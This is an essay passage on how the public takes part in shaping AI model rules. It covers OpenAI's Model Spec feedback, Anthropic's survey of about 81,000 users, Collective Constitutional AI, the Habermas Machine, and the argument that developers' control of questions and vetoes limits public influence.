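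OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people to read. Any employee can propose changes, and a group drawn from several departments approves them. OpenAI reports that many changes since the first version in 2024 came from public feedback, which it gathered through forms, published criticism and consultations. Before the February 2025 version, it also ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people. These participants were not representative, but they influenced some of the changes, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the Spec's text came from public input.

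In the largest exercise published in 2026, nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page dates the study to March. The users came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*. A company could learn from their answers which problems matter to its users, such as the lack of free time that many of them wanted to fix. But the company couldn't learn from such a wish how its model should answer a question about abortion.

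### Who asks and who decides

| Exercise | Who chose the questions | What participants supplied | Who decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Organisers began with 21 statements, and participants added most of the rest | Rules and votes | Researchers filtered, merged and reworded the rules |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI selected the prompts | Rankings, reasons and criteria | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
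| Habermas Machine | Researchers | Opinions and criticism | The model wrote each statement, and the group rated it |

Asking participants for reasons helps a developer decide new cases, and asking them for statements lets them raise subjects the organisers had not considered. Both take time, so consultations produce far less material than preference collection does. The public constitution contains 95 ideas, while Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. A rule can in principle apply to more cases than any number of comparisons, but its effect depends on how a model interprets it. Developers could combine the two methods by asking participants to agree on a principle and then judge answers that follow it in different ways. This would show where people who agree that answers should be "respectful", for example, disagree about what that means.

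Choosing the questions gives the organiser a good deal of power. OpenAI's participants could criticise the answers they saw, but had little opportunity to say the company should have asked about something else. Polis gives participants more control over the agenda, although the organisers of Collective Constitutional AI still decided which statements were out of scope.

The developer's power to overrule the public matters even more. Developers should sometimes use it, since a majority may support something dangerous or unfair to a minority. But if a company can reject any proposal, the public is only giving advice, even when the sample is perfectly representative. Gabriel's standard requires a process that favours no party arbitrarily, and here the developer both writes the questions and has a veto.

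Outsiders could take over some of these decisions. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Her proposal concerns the pace of AI development, but a similar assembly could review rules for models. Governments may be less able to intervene, at least in the United States. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argue that regulating the contents of these documents raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

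A company could also give up part of its veto voluntarily. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals for its highest-level rules, which users and developers cannot override. OpenAI could keep control of those rules and let a representative panel make binding decisions about some defaults, such as when a model should volunteer a moral opinion. Users who disliked a default could still change it.
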